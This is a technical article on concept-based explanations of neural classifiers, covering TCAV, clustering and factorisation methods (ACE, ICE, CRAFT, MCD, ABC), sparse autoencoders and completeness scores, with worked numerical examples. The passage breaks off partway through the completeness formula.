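# Discovering concepts in a classifier's activations and checking them with nearest neighbours

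## What concept vectors and their nearest neighbours are

Concept-based explanation methods describe how a trained classifier reaches its outputs in terms that people already use, such as stripes, grass or harsh criticism of a film. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program that passes its input through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's numbers. Training sets millions of constants in that arithmetic, none of which has a name.

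A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, shades each pixel of a picture by how strongly it affects the output, but people can misread these maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, and checked separately whether each network depended more on the picture or on the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people, who correctly judged which one the network depended on more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

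To find concepts, researchers look in a network's activations, rather than the input pixels, for a direction that matches something recognisable. They check the match by examining the images or phrases whose activations lie closest to that direction.

### Splitting the classifier

We can treat a classifier f as two parts, split at a chosen layer. The first part, Φ, turns an input x into the numbers at that layer, called activations. The second part, h, turns those activations into a probability for each class, so f(x) = h(Φ(x)).

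The numbers at the cut are the activation. If there are 512 of them, they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) choose where to cut by starting at the layer closest to the output and moving back until the user is happy with the concepts. Earlier layers tend to hold more specific, less abstract concepts.

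Many networks keep separate numbers for separate parts of the input. VGG-16, an image classifier introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), shrinks a picture of 224 × 224 pixels in stages to a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 512 numbers at each. One could treat this layer as a single list of 25,088 numbers, but Yeh and colleagues treat it as 49 activations of 512 numbers each, one for each part of the picture. They write φ(xₜ) for the activation of part t. In their work on film reviews, a part is ten consecutive words.

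How large is a part? The region of the input that feeds into one position is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width. Start from 1. For each layer, take the width of its sliding window minus 1, multiply by the step sizes of all earlier layers, and add the result. VGG-16 has five blocks of layers. Its convolutions use windows 3 wide that move one position at a time, and each block ends in a pooling layer with a window 2 wide that moves two. The blocks contribute 5, 10, 28, 56 and 112, which makes 212 pixels in all, with neighbouring fields 32 pixels apart. (Yeh and colleagues give 164 pixels and a spacing of 16 for the same grid, but by the formula those figures belong to a layer slightly earlier, where the grid is still 14 × 14.)

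The 49 parts therefore overlap heavily. Two parts that are side by side share 180 of their 212 columns of pixels, and the middle part covers the whole picture except for a margin of six pixels. In Inception-V3, a later image classifier common in this literature, the field at the final grid is 1,311 pixels wide, far wider than the picture. Pixels near the centre of a field affect the activation more than those at its edge, which partly justifies showing a person only a crop around the centre, though the crop leaves out some of what went into the activation.

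### Directions, dot products and neighbours

A concept vector is a direction in activation space proposed to represent a concept. The dot product of an activation and the concept vector measures how far the activation lies along that direction. To compute it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers per part, the concept vector is c = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and one part has the activation a = (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. Because c has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), this is also the projection of a onto c, which is how far a extends in that direction. Dividing 2.8 by the length of a, which is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives about 0.93, the cosine of the angle between a and c. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is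 more than 90 degrees.

Yeh and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so that no part ranks high just because its activation is large. A high dot product then means that the part is close to the concept. They think low dot products show only that a part is not close, and that the differences among them are meaningless, so they set those below a threshold to zero.

To find the nearest neighbours of a concept vector, one computes its dot product with the activations of every part of every sample in a collection and takes the parts with the highest values. In a classifier of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues found one vector whose nearest patches show grass and another whose nearest patches show oval heads with large, round, black eyes. In a classifier of film reviews, the phrases nearest to one vector include "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", and the word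 "worst" appears 168 times among its 500 nearest neighbours. The method produces only a vector and a ranking, so a person has to look at the neighbours and choose labels such as "grass" or "harsh criticism".

### TCAV: concepts from labelled examples

The best-known way to get a concept vector, which Kim and colleagues call Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts from the label. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The sets can be small; in one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through Φ and fits a linear classifier to the activations to find a flat boundary with the striped examples on one side and the random ones on the other. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to that boundary and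 points to the striped side.

When the activation of a zebra photograph moves a tiny step along v, the zebra score may rise or fall. Its rate of change is the directional derivative, which is the dot product ∇hₖ(Φ(x)) · v. The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the score for class k changes with each number in the activation. (Kim and colleagues use the raw class score, before its conversion into a probability.) With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a gradient of (0.5, −1, 0.25), the derivative is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the score rises. For a second photograph with a gradient of (−1, 2, 0.5), it is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the score falls.

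The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the class score rises. If it rises for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of each rise doesn't matter, so a concept can reach 0.9 while barely changing the class score.

Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. On two widely used image classifiers, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. "Dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but failed the test.

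Kim and colleagues also checked their vectors by sorting pictures, an early use of nearest neighbours. They learned a vector from photographs of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to it. The top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up something about suits and ties. A vector's neighbours can therefore reveal what was really in the example pictures.

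Later work has shown that a concept vector may not match its label exactly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) notes that the linear classifiers typically get 80–95% of examples right, so some examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary. It also shows that a vector can encode more than the labelled concept, as when one labelled "striped" also encodes "red". TCAV flattens a layer's activations into one long list that preserves position, so a vector may represent stripes only on the left side of the picture. The vector also varies with the choice of random photographs, although *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that this variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

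### Why look for concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of, and collecting more photographs doesn't change that. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argue that the list of possible concepts is endless and that whoever chooses which ones to test may leave out the right ones. In their results, the most important concept for Inception-V3's "basketball" class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst might have thought to test jerseys, but a list based on what basketball is about would probably have included only balls, hoops and courts.

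Yeh and colleagues add that hand-picked examples may build in what the analyst already believes, and that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still account for little of what the classifier does. They measure how much the concepts account for with completeness, the share of the classifier's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores alone can recover. Ghorbani and colleagues' answer was ACE, which clusters pieces of images by their activations and then scores each cluster with TCAV.

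### The assumption of a single direction

Finding concept vectors without labels still relies on another assumption, which Walker (2024) splits into two parts in *Concept Boundary Vectors*. The first is that a flat boundary can separate the activations of different concepts. The second is that a concept's activations are similar enough for one vector to capture most of its meaning.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute because its defender can always reply that a counterexample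 is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is testable only for one named feature, in one layer of one model, on one dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, likewise treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) objects that a concept may not be linearly separable in a classifier's activations, even when the classes are. For example, a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart might place the four classes at the corners of a square in activation space, with tigers opposite zebras and lions opposite cows. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can classify all four animals perfectly. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The network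 never saw the label "striped", and nothing in its training required it to group the striped animals together.

To address this, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one, so that a concept becomes a region which may consist of several clusters. On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones at identifying unseen examples of a concept, especially in the last layers. They then compared both the share of each class that falls inside the region and the TCAV score with the true share of the class's examples that show the concept.

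| Dataset | Correlation with true share: region score | Correlation with true share: TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The accuracy result supports the objection better than this table does. TCAV measures whether the class score rises along a vector, and a classifier might not use a feature that every member of a class has, so a TCAV score can differ from the true share without being wrong. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's own medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, a flat boundary recognised tumour grades with 90–100% accuracy. Some concepts are linearly separable and some are not, so each one has to be checked.

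If a concept is scattered, a method that searches for single directions will probably return it as several vectors, such as one for tiger stripes and another for zebra stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues found something similar when ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. They left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should count as one concept.

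### Three requirements for a concept

Whether to merge the three seas depends on what one wants from a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues thought a concept was too hard to define precisely and listed three properties it should have. A concept should be meaningful, so that an example of it makes sense on its own and different people attach similar meanings to it. It should be coherent, which means that its examples look alike and differ from the examples of other concepts. It should also be important, which means that it has to be present for the classifier to predict the class correctly.

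Coherence and meaningfulness don't always occur together. A set of single black pixels is perfectly coherent, since its members are identical, but a black pixel means nothing on its own. Conversely, a wheel, a face and a patch of sky cut from photographs of police vans are each meaningful, but together they don't form a concept. ACE did occasionally return incoherent clusters, although none ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes that Ghorbani and colleagues examined. They suggest that the method may have made an error in such cases, or that the network may treat things as similar that people don't. If the second explanation is right, an incoherent set of neighbours is only weak evidence that the direction plays no role in the classifier.

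Asphalt is the standard example of a concept that fails only the importance requirement. It easily meets the requirements of meaning and coherence, because it appears in almost every photograph of a police van and anyone can recognise it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was unimportant for the class, while the lettering "Police" was important. A person can't discover this by looking through the nearest neighbours of the asphalt vector, because the patches look the same whether or not h uses them.

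A high score on a test such as TCAV does not prove that a concept is important to the classifier either. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-16 network to classify skin lesions, then examined it with images into which they had inserted an artificial microscope lens. The lens was absent from the training images, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. Scores based on concept activation vectors nonetheless indicated that the lens was considerably important. So did the score from a linear probe, a classifier fitted to read the concept off the activations, and this score rose as the researchers made the lens coincide more often with melanoma in the test images. Rane and colleagues' own method, which accounts for such correlations, put the importance of the lens below 1% in the last two layers. The lens was still detectable in the early layers,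 but the network had filtered it out before the output.

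## Finding concept vectors by clustering and factorising activations

To discover concepts without labels, researchers run many image patches or phrases through Φ and stack the activations in a table A, with one row for each patch or phrase and one column for each number in the layer. They then look for a small set of directions whose weighted sums approximately rebuild every row, so that A ≈ UVᵀ. Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U holds one patch or phrase's scores on those vectors. This problem is called dictionary learning, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts the known methods as versions of it. The methods differ mainly in how they cut up the input and which values they allow in U and V.

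### ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE to explain one class at a time. They applied it to 100 classes of Inception-V3 with the following settings.

1. Take 50 random training images of the class.
2. Divide each image into 15 segments, then again into 50 and again into 80. The tool for this, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Coarse segments tend to contain whole objects, and fine ones contain textures.
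3. Resize each segment to the network's input size, with grey filling any empty area, and record its activation at the layer called mixed_8.
4. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster and discard the rest.
6. Remove clusters that represent too few of the images.
7. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the concept's examples, and rank the clusters by that score.

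K-means starts with 25 provisional centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the activations and their centres. The procedure can still end with a poor grouping, so the result may depend on where the centres started. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried other clustering algorithms, but k-means worked best. Affinity propagation, for example, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters that they then had to merge.

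Step 5 discards most of the segments. The three rounds of segmentation produce 145 segments per image, or 7,250 per class, and step 5 keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) object in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that ACE gives no way to tell how much information is lost as a result.

Step 6 deals with cases such as a lawn that fills one photograph. Its segments all look alike, so they form a tight cluster, but the cluster reveals nothing about the class. Ghorbani and colleagues keep a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images. They also keep it if the segments come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. (No cluster of 40 segments could pass the last two rules with 50 images, so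 the sizes presumably refer to the clusters before step 5.)

The segments are a weak point. SLIC uses only pixel values, and Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) point out in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that its segments need not match anything the classifier represents. Resizing also loses the segment's original scale. An enlarged piece of a wheel on a grey background looks unlike anything in the training data, and its activation may partly reflect the background.

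### K-means, NMF and PCA on four activations

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers for each part of an image. Two patches of grass have the activations (4, 0) and (5, 0), and two faces have (0, 4) and (0, 5).

| Method | Directions | How it rebuilds (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, two clusters | (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5) | 1 × the first centre = (4.5, 0) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, two concepts | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 × the first direction = (5, 0) |
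| Principal component analysis, first component | (1, −1)/√2 | average + 3.54 × the component = (4.75, −0.25) |

K-means gives each part a row of U with a 1 for its cluster and 0s everywhere else. Both grass patches therefore get the same row, which loses the difference between 4 and 5.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables, and allows no negative numbers in U or V. In this example, it returns the two axes, with scores of 4 and 5 for the grass and 4 and 5 for the faces, and rebuilds all four activations exactly. Because nothing is negative, concepts can add to one another but cannot cancel out. The activations must not be negative either, which is true of many image classifiers because their layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

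Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation, here (2.25, 2.25), and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. The first component here is the contrast (1, −1)/√2. The grass patches score 2.83 and 3.54 on it, and the faces score −2.83 and −3.54, so one end shows grass and the other shows faces. Someone who looked only at the highest scores would call it "grass", but a patch with plenty of both, at (4, 4), scores zero, as does a patch with neither, at (0, 0). The component captures about 99% of the variation with one number per patch, but it mixes two concepts that a person would want to keep apart.

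The three methods also differ in how many concepts they use to describe each part. *A Holistic Approach* notes that k-means gives extremely sparse scores, PCA gives dense ones, and NMF falls in between. It also cites earlier findings that NMF produces especially interpretable concepts, although it rebuilds the activations less accurately than PCA. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that PCA computes scores from activations linearly, whereas k-means and NMF compute them non-linearly and are linear only in rebuilding activations from scores. It suggests, as a belief rather than a result, that this non-linear step may be essential for finding good concepts.

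A weakness of NMF is that its answer may not be unique, although the four activations don't show this. If the grass patches were at (4, 1) and (5, 1) and the faces at (1, 4) and (1, 5), the two axes would still rebuild everything exactly, but so would the directions (5, 1) and (1, 5). The reconstruction error would be zero for both pairs, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

### ICE and CRAFT

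Zhang and colleagues' method, Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), uses the positions in the network's activation grid instead of ACE's segments. An image with a 7 × 7 grid contributes 49 rows to A, and NMF factorises the rows from all the training images of a class. To describe a new image, ICE keeps V fixed and solves only for U. ICE needs no grey filling and discards no segments. Feeding the rebuilt activations UVᵀ into h shows how far the predictions change.

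The last layers have wide receptive fields, so a vector that scores highly at the position of a dog's ear may partly reflect the rest of the dog.

Later papers sometimes describe ICE in ways that don't match Zhang and colleagues' own account, in which every position is a separate row with no record of where it came from. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) describes ICE as treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using SLIC segments.

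CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, also uses NMF but takes random crops of the pictures. It enlarges each crop to the input size, runs it through the network and averages the activations over all positions, so each crop gives one row of the matrix. This avoids the problem with receptive fields, because a crop's activation can depend only on what is in the crop. Crops also need no filling, and the training data for many networks already includes them. NMF allows a crop to contain several concepts, so a crop showing a wheel on asphalt can score on both, whereas ACE has to put it in one cluster.

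Fel and colleagues choose the images by the network's prediction rather than by their label. To explain "shovel", they collect every image the network classifies as a shovel, including its mistakes. One such mistake was a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

CRAFT also factorises activations recursively. In the last layers, a classifier's activations for one class tend to merge, because the network only has to separate the classes, so a single concept vector can represent several different things. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores on it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those. For example, this splits a concept for the class "parachute" into several sub-concepts.

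The random crops often cut through an object or include several, which can make a concept's examples confusing. CRAFT also lacks a unique answer because it uses NMF. Finding the best factorisation is too slow for large tables, so Fel and colleagues use an approximation that alternates between improving U and V. They report that results varied little between runs in their tests, but they can't guarantee this.

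### Singular vectors, and how to split them

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations' total squared length they account for. PCA is the same calculation with the average subtracted first. On the four activations, SVD without that subtraction produces a tie. The total squared length is 82, and every direction accounts for 41 of it, including the axes and (1, −1)/√2. Adding one more grass patch at (3, 0) would break the tie, and SVD would return the axes. Exact ties are unlikely in a real layer, but when two directions are nearly tied, a small change in the sample can rotate both.

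In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) present a three-step method based on SVD. They first average each image's activations over all positions and decompose the resulting table.

The second step ranks the directions, because activations may vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the output. For each image, Graziani and colleagues multiply the activation by the gradient of the class's output, element by element, and project the product onto each direction. The multiplication keeps a barely active feature from scoring high just because its gradient is large. They average the result over the class and compare it with the average for all other classes, in units of standard deviation. The directions with the largest differences become candidates.

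The third step finds candidate directions that mix unrelated things and splits them. The top candidate for "police van" in Inception-V3, for example, responded to tyres and police lettering, but also to the chests and paws of dogs. Graziani and colleagues cluster the activations of the images that score highest on a direction. If several clusters emerge, the centre of each becomes a separate concept vector. They drop clusters that are too small, for instance those with fewer than five images. The police van direction split into one vector for the lettering and one for dog fur, and another direction split into babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The new vectors are no longer at right angles to each other.

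Most singular vectors in the layer examined formed a single cluster, so they needed no splitting, while many individual neurons formed two or more. This supports SVD as a starting point, but one can't assume a singular vector represents a single concept without looking at its clusters.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Every method described so far gives each concept a single direction. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that nothing in training forces a network to represent concepts as single directions, or to put those directions at right angles. In their method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), a concept is a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space. For example, grass might vary from short to long along one direction and from green to dry along another, and MCD could treat the plane containing both directions as one concept.

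MCD finds these subspaces with sparse subspace clustering. For each activation, the algorithm searches for the smallest set of other activations that can be combined to rebuild it. In the example, (4, 0) is 0.8 × (5, 0), and the face activations don't help rebuild it. Activations that rebuild each other end up in the same cluster even if they are far apart, whereas k-means groups activations only by distance. MCD then runs PCA within each cluster to get the directions that span its subspace, and uses a standard estimate of the cluster's dimension to choose how many to keep.

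The leftover subspace contains everything at right angles to all the concepts. MCD can split any activation into one piece per concept plus a leftover piece, and the length of each concept's piece measures how strongly that concept is present. For "police van", Vielhaben and colleagues interpret the concepts as windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres, with a leftover that is mainly background.

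Such a split is unique only if no concept can be built from the others. Vielhaben and colleagues make the weaker assumption that no two subspaces overlap. The lines from the origin through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) don't overlap, but the activation (1, 1) could be one unit of the third concept or one unit each of the first two.

Subspaces also make neighbours harder to interpret. Two parts can both lie in a concept's subspace but point in different directions within it, so the top examples may look less alike than those of a single vector. In practice, though, the main complaint has been that different concepts are hard to tell apart. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, found that people could often recognise MCD's concepts individually but struggled to distinguish those of the same class. The highlighted regions are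 also blocky, because MCD, like ICE, uses grid positions.

HU-MCD is a version of MCD that returns to using image segments. It divides 400 images per class with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-drawn outlines, and keeps the finest available segments that cover at least 1% of the image. It then applies sparse subspace clustering and PCA, as MCD does.

HU-MCD avoids ACE's grey filling by passing a mask through the network along with the picture, so that each layer ignores values that come only from hidden pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues start the masking after the first layer, because masking in the first layer can blur away the shape of a neatly cut object such as a tyre. The network therefore receives a narrow band of pixels around each segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the picture, they shrink it slightly, since the edge of a large background could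 otherwise reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to ACE applies here too, because the outlines come from a different network than the one under study. If a classifier responds to something without an outline, such as a colour cast over half the picture, Segment Anything is unlikely to isolate it.

### Segments cut from the classifier's own activations

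Bianchi and colleagues' Activation-Based Concepts (ABC) instead uses the activations to choose where to cut. Each of a layer's numbers forms a map over the grid positions, and many of these maps are active in the same region. ABC clusters similar maps and averages each cluster, which leaves three to eight maps per picture. It runs SLIC on each averaged map at three resolutions and picks the segment that best covers the most active 5% of the map. It then cuts the rectangle around that segment out of the original picture.

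ABC feeds these rectangles into the network without changing their shape, since a convolutional network can process pictures of any size once its final layers have been adapted. It then averages the activations over positions and uses NMF to find directions. For each direction, ABC computes a separate concept vector by averaging the activations of the 50 highest-scoring patches and subtracting the average for 500 random pictures. This vector can be compared directly with one made from hand-picked examples.

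A refinement step removes concepts whose patches have an average cosine similarity below 0.5 and can merge concepts whose vectors have a similarity above 0.85. For the class "volcano", it merged two concepts that both showed clouds and smoke and removed one that Bianchi and colleagues could not interpret. They set both thresholds by eye. A concept removed by the first threshold may still matter to the classifier, so the refined list may be less complete. ABC also needs a layer made up of maps, and it does not yet work on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.

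### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but uses only a few of them for any one activation. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes it in two steps. The encoder turns an activation a into scores, z = σ(W₁(a − b) + b₁), where W₁, b and b₁ are learned constants and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many scores to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as â = W₂z + b. The columns of W₂ are the concept vectors. In the basic version, training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λΣ|zₖ|, where the second term penalises large scores and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k highest scores.

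The autoencoder learns so many directions because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has numbers by placing them in directions that are almost perpendicular. With only the two axes, the activation (3, 3) has scores of 3 and 3, giving a penalty of 6λ. If the autoencoder also has the direction (1, 1)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation with a single score of 4.24, and the penalty falls to 4.24λ. Training therefore favours the third direction if such activations are common. This is a mistake if the part simply shows a face on grass rather than something new.

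Sparsity can also split what people would consider a single concept. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, describe how a concept spreads across many of an autoencoder's directions, so an analyst has to decide which ones belong together. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different sets of directions.

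Chiaburu and colleagues list three properties that autoencoder training usually aims for: more directions than the layer has dimensions, directions that are nearly at right angles, and few active scores per input. They stress that an autoencoder can have all three without its directions meaning anything to a person.

### A codebook for text

For language models, Garg and colleagues propose CLVQ-VAE, which assigns each word exactly one concept. An encoder slightly adjusts the word's activation from a lower layer, and the method then replaces the result with the nearest vector in a codebook of 400 concept vectors, much as k-means assigns a point to a centre. During training, it picks randomly among the five nearest vectors, favouring closer ones, so that it uses more of the codebook.

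CLVQ-VAE's decoder predicts the activations of a higher layer, whereas the autoencoders above reconstruct their own input. In the language model RoBERTa, for example, it predicts layer 12 from layer 8. The training loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1‖z − e‖², where y is the higher layer's activation, ŷ is the prediction, z is the encoder's output and e is the codebook vector that replaces z. The second term keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook.

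The same word can map to different concept vectors depending on its context. For example, "entertainment" mapped to one vector in a negative film review and to another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the words assigned to the first vector, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to the second.

CLVQ-VAE's decoder also receives the encoder's output from before the replacement. Garg and colleagues included this path so that the codebook could omit minor details and represent broader concepts. Because of this path, an accurate prediction of the higher layer doesn't prove that the codebook holds the information used to make it.

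### What the choice of layer changes

The choice of layer determines which inputs lie close together. Ghorbani and colleagues found that earlier layers were better at grouping textures and colours and later layers at grouping objects, so they chose mixed_8 as a compromise. To check whether a network distinguishes two kinds of fur, an analyst should probably use an earlier layer than they would to find heads and wheels.

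Zhang and colleagues, Vielhaben and colleagues and Bianchi and colleagues all prefer the last layer with a spatial grid, partly because little computation follows it. In many networks, only an average over positions and a weighted sum come after this layer. A concept vector then has the same effect on the class score for every picture, and this effect can be calculated directly from the weights. At earlier layers, the effect varies from picture to picture and has to be estimated.

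This convenience has a drawback, because Fel and colleagues observed that concepts merge in the last layers. A vector there may have an exactly known effect and still represent several concepts. CRAFT's recursion is one way to address this. It finds an important concept in the late layer, then uses an earlier layer to split that concept into its parts.

### What the number of concepts changes

With one cluster, k-means would place the centre of the four activations at (2.25, 2.25), halfway between grass and faces. With three, it would have to split one pair, so "grass" might become "weak grass" and "strong grass". Too few concepts produce mixtures and too many produce near-duplicates. The methods choose the number of concepts in different ways.

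| Method | How it sets the number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Fixed in advance | 25 per class, before removals |
| ICE | Chosen by the user | 5 to 50 tested per class |
| MCD | Enough to cover half of the class's weights | Varies by class |
| HU-MCD | Average number of segments per picture | Varies by class |
| ABC | Most coherent set between 7 and 20, then filtered and merged | 4 to 12 per class |
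| CLVQ-VAE | Fixed in advance | 400 for the whole dataset |

MCD's rule uses the weights w that turn the last layer's activation into the class score. If w⊥ is the part of w in the leftover subspace, the covered share is η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|². For w = (1, 2, 2) and concepts that span the first two axes, w⊥ is (0, 0, 2) and η is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56, just above the threshold of 0.5. Vielhaben and colleagues call η "completeness", the same name Yeh and colleagues use for their measure, but η depends only on the weights, whereas Yeh and colleagues' measure depends on accuracy.

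In PCA, adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but in NMF, as Bianchi and colleagues point out, changing the number of directions can change all of them, so a concept found with 10 directions may have no counterpart among 12. ABC therefore tries a range of numbers and keeps the set whose patches are most similar to each other on average. Similarity here means similar activations in the network, so ABC may favour concepts whose patches a person would not find similar.

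Garg and colleagues tested five codebook sizes with RoBERTa on film reviews and measured how many vectors were effectively in use. The number was about 30 for a codebook of 50, 139 for 400, and only 185 for 1,200. They chose 400 because small codebooks force different concepts to share a vector, while large ones leave most vectors unused and may split concepts.

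## Training concept vectors to preserve the classifier's predictions

Most of the methods above look for directions that rebuild the activations accurately, but small errors in the rebuilt activations can still change the prediction. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is 20 or −20 and has no effect on the prediction, while the second is 1 or −1 and determines the class. If all four combinations are equally common, PCA with one component keeps only the first number, which accounts for 99.8% of the variance. The rebuilt activations then contain no information about the class, so h cannot predict it better than chance.

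This can also happen with real classifiers. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that the classifier ResNet-34 labelled correctly, replaced their activations with versions rebuilt by NMF, and ran the rest of the network on these. With CRAFT's factorisation, the network still labelled only 40% of the train images correctly.

Yeh and colleagues, who first posted their method in 2019, instead train the concept vectors on predictions, keeping the classifier fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors in small steps so that the classifier's later layers can predict the right label from how close the parts are to the vectors. The method learns one set of vectors for all classes, whereas ACE, ICE and CRAFT produce a separate set for each class.

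### From activations to concept scores and back

For an input with T parts and d numbers per part, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Run the input through Φ and scale each part's activation to length 1.
2. Take the dot product of each activation with each of the m concept vectors, which also have length 1.
3. Set every dot product below a threshold β to zero.
4. Scale the m results for each part to length 1. These are the part's concept scores.
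5. Join the scores of all the parts into one list of T × m numbers.
6. Feed this list to a small network g, which returns T × d numbers, as many as the original layer had.
7. Run h on these numbers to get a probability for each class.

For the activation (2, 1, 2) from earlier and three concept vectors, (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), step 1 gives the dot products 0.93, 0.33 and 0.13. With β = 0.2, the third becomes zero. Dividing the resulting list (0.93, 0.33, 0) by its length, 0.99, gives the concept scores (0.94, 0.34, 0).

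The two scaling steps discard information. Step 1 turns the grass patches at (4, 0) and (5, 0) into the same point, (1, 0). Step 4 likewise turns the scores (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0). The network g therefore receives the mixture of concepts in each part but not how strongly the part shows them.

The threshold can also remove information that the classifier needs. In the opening example, the direction (0, 1) decides the class, but the scaled activations have dot products of only 0.05 or −0.05 with it. A β of 0.2 sets all of these to zero. A β of 0 sets only the negative ones to zero, and step 4 then raises the others to 1, which separates the classes perfectly.

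The function g converts the scores into an input that h can process. For example, with the 49 parts of VGG-16 and ten concepts, g would turn 490 numbers into 25,088. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units (the intermediate numbers between the layers), though their definition also allows g to be a linear map.

Yeh and colleagues could have trained a new network to predict the class directly from the scores. They give two reasons for going through h instead. The result then depends on the structure and constants of the classifier they want to explain, and training takes much less computation because g is the only network that has to be trained. But g is itself quite powerful, and Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that it can reach high accuracy even from random concepts.

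### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues assume that if a set of concepts is sufficient, its scores contain everything needed to recover the classifier's output. They measure how close a set comes to this with the completeness score

η = (A − r) / (F − r),

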